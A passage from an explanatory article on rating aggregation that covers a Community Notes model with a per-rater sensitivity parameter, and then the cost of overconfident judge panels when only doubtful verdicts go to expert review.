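Here μ is the average rating, αᵢ is the contributor's general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and βⱼ is the note's quality. The product γᵢδⱼ represents political alignment. It is positive if the contributor and the note are on the same side of a scale that the algorithm learns from the ratings, and negative if they are on opposite sides. If only one side likes a note, this product accounts for the ratings and the estimated quality stays low, so a note needs support from both sides to get a high quality score.

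The ratings table is very sparse, since a typical contributor rates fewer than 1% of notes. The algorithm therefore pools heavily, using a penalty that shrinks every parameter except μ towards zero. It initially treats a new contributor as politically neutral, and a new note needs several good ratings before its score rises much.

After removing the general tendency and the political component, the existing algorithm gives every contributor the same influence on a note's quality. Goyal and colleagues replace βⱼ with ρᵢβⱼ, where ρᵢ measures how strongly a contributor's remaining ratings follow quality. Someone who rates at random should have ρᵢ = 0. The penalty on this parameter pulls it towards 1, so without much data the model stays close to the existing one. Write dᵢⱼ for the part of the rating that is left after removing the other components. The estimate is then

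ρᵢ = (Σⱼ dᵢⱼβⱼ + λ)/(Σⱼ βⱼ² + λ), or zero if that is negative,

with λ about 2.2 in their data. Suppose the quality scores of the notes are typically 0.2 away from zero. Someone whose ratings are unrelated to quality would have an expected ρᵢ of about 0.85 after ten notes and 0.35 after 100. In the fitted model, 98% of contributors had values between 0.48 and 1.45.

Weighting contributors by how well the model predicts their ratings, a more familiar method, would have made things worse. Committed partisans are highly predictable, so they would have gained influence for the same reason judges A and B did in the three-judge example.

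As with other rater parameters, R determines how well ρᵢ can be estimated. Goyal and colleagues split each contributor's ratings in half and estimated the sensitivity from each half, without a penalty. The two estimates correlated at 0.33 for contributors with 20 to 50 ratings and at 0.89 for those with 500 or more. About a quarter of the contributors had fewer than 20 ratings, and the pull towards 1 matters most for them.

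On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy. For example, it needed about 30 ratings to match the existing model's accuracy at 40. Nobody knows a note's true quality, so accuracy here means closeness to each model's own later estimate. A model that quickly settled on a wrong estimate would therefore also score as accurate.

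Goyal and colleagues provide a partial check by simulating ratings of notes whose quality is known, while keeping the real pattern of who rated what. The new parameter reduced the squared error in note quality by only about 6% when there were no bad raters, but by 26% when 30% of raters ignored quality and by 37% when half did. The simulated raters either followed quality fully or ignored it, which suits the new model. The small gain with no bad raters is more reassuring, because it suggests that pooling kept the extra parameter from doing harm.

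### What overconfidence costs when only doubtful items get reviewed

To save money, many overseers accept confident verdicts automatically and send only the doubtful ones to an expert. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes two ways to measure doubt about a single verdict. Vote entropy depends only on how the votes split, and is highest for an even split. Dawid-Skene entropy uses the probabilities from the Dawid-Skene model, which account for the judges' estimated error rates.

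In the three-judge example, suppose the overseer has 1,000 items and sends any verdict with less than 95% confidence to an expert. Under the Dawid-Skene model, those are the 100 items on which A and B disagree. The expert finds ten errors among them. The overseer accepts the other 900 verdicts and, based on the model's stated probabilities, expects about three to be wrong. In fact 250 are wrong, including 225 where A and B outvoted C and C was right.

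Plain vote counts would have been a better way to choose items for review. The judges disagree in some way on 390 items, and an expert who reviewed a random 100 of them would find about 60 errors. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because the items on which A and B disagree would still be reviewed first, even though their labels are 90% accurate.

An overseer can't use vote counts to find mistakes that every judge makes. In Kohli's MNLI data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. An overseer who sent for review only the 681 items where the judges disagreed would catch 251 of the panel's 280 errors and miss the other 29.

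The only way to find such errors is to have experts check some of the confident verdicts too. A small sample is enough if it is random. If 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 100 would put the error rate at roughly 9%, give or take three points. The experts should judge the items without seeing the panel's verdicts, so that they don't repeat its mistakes.
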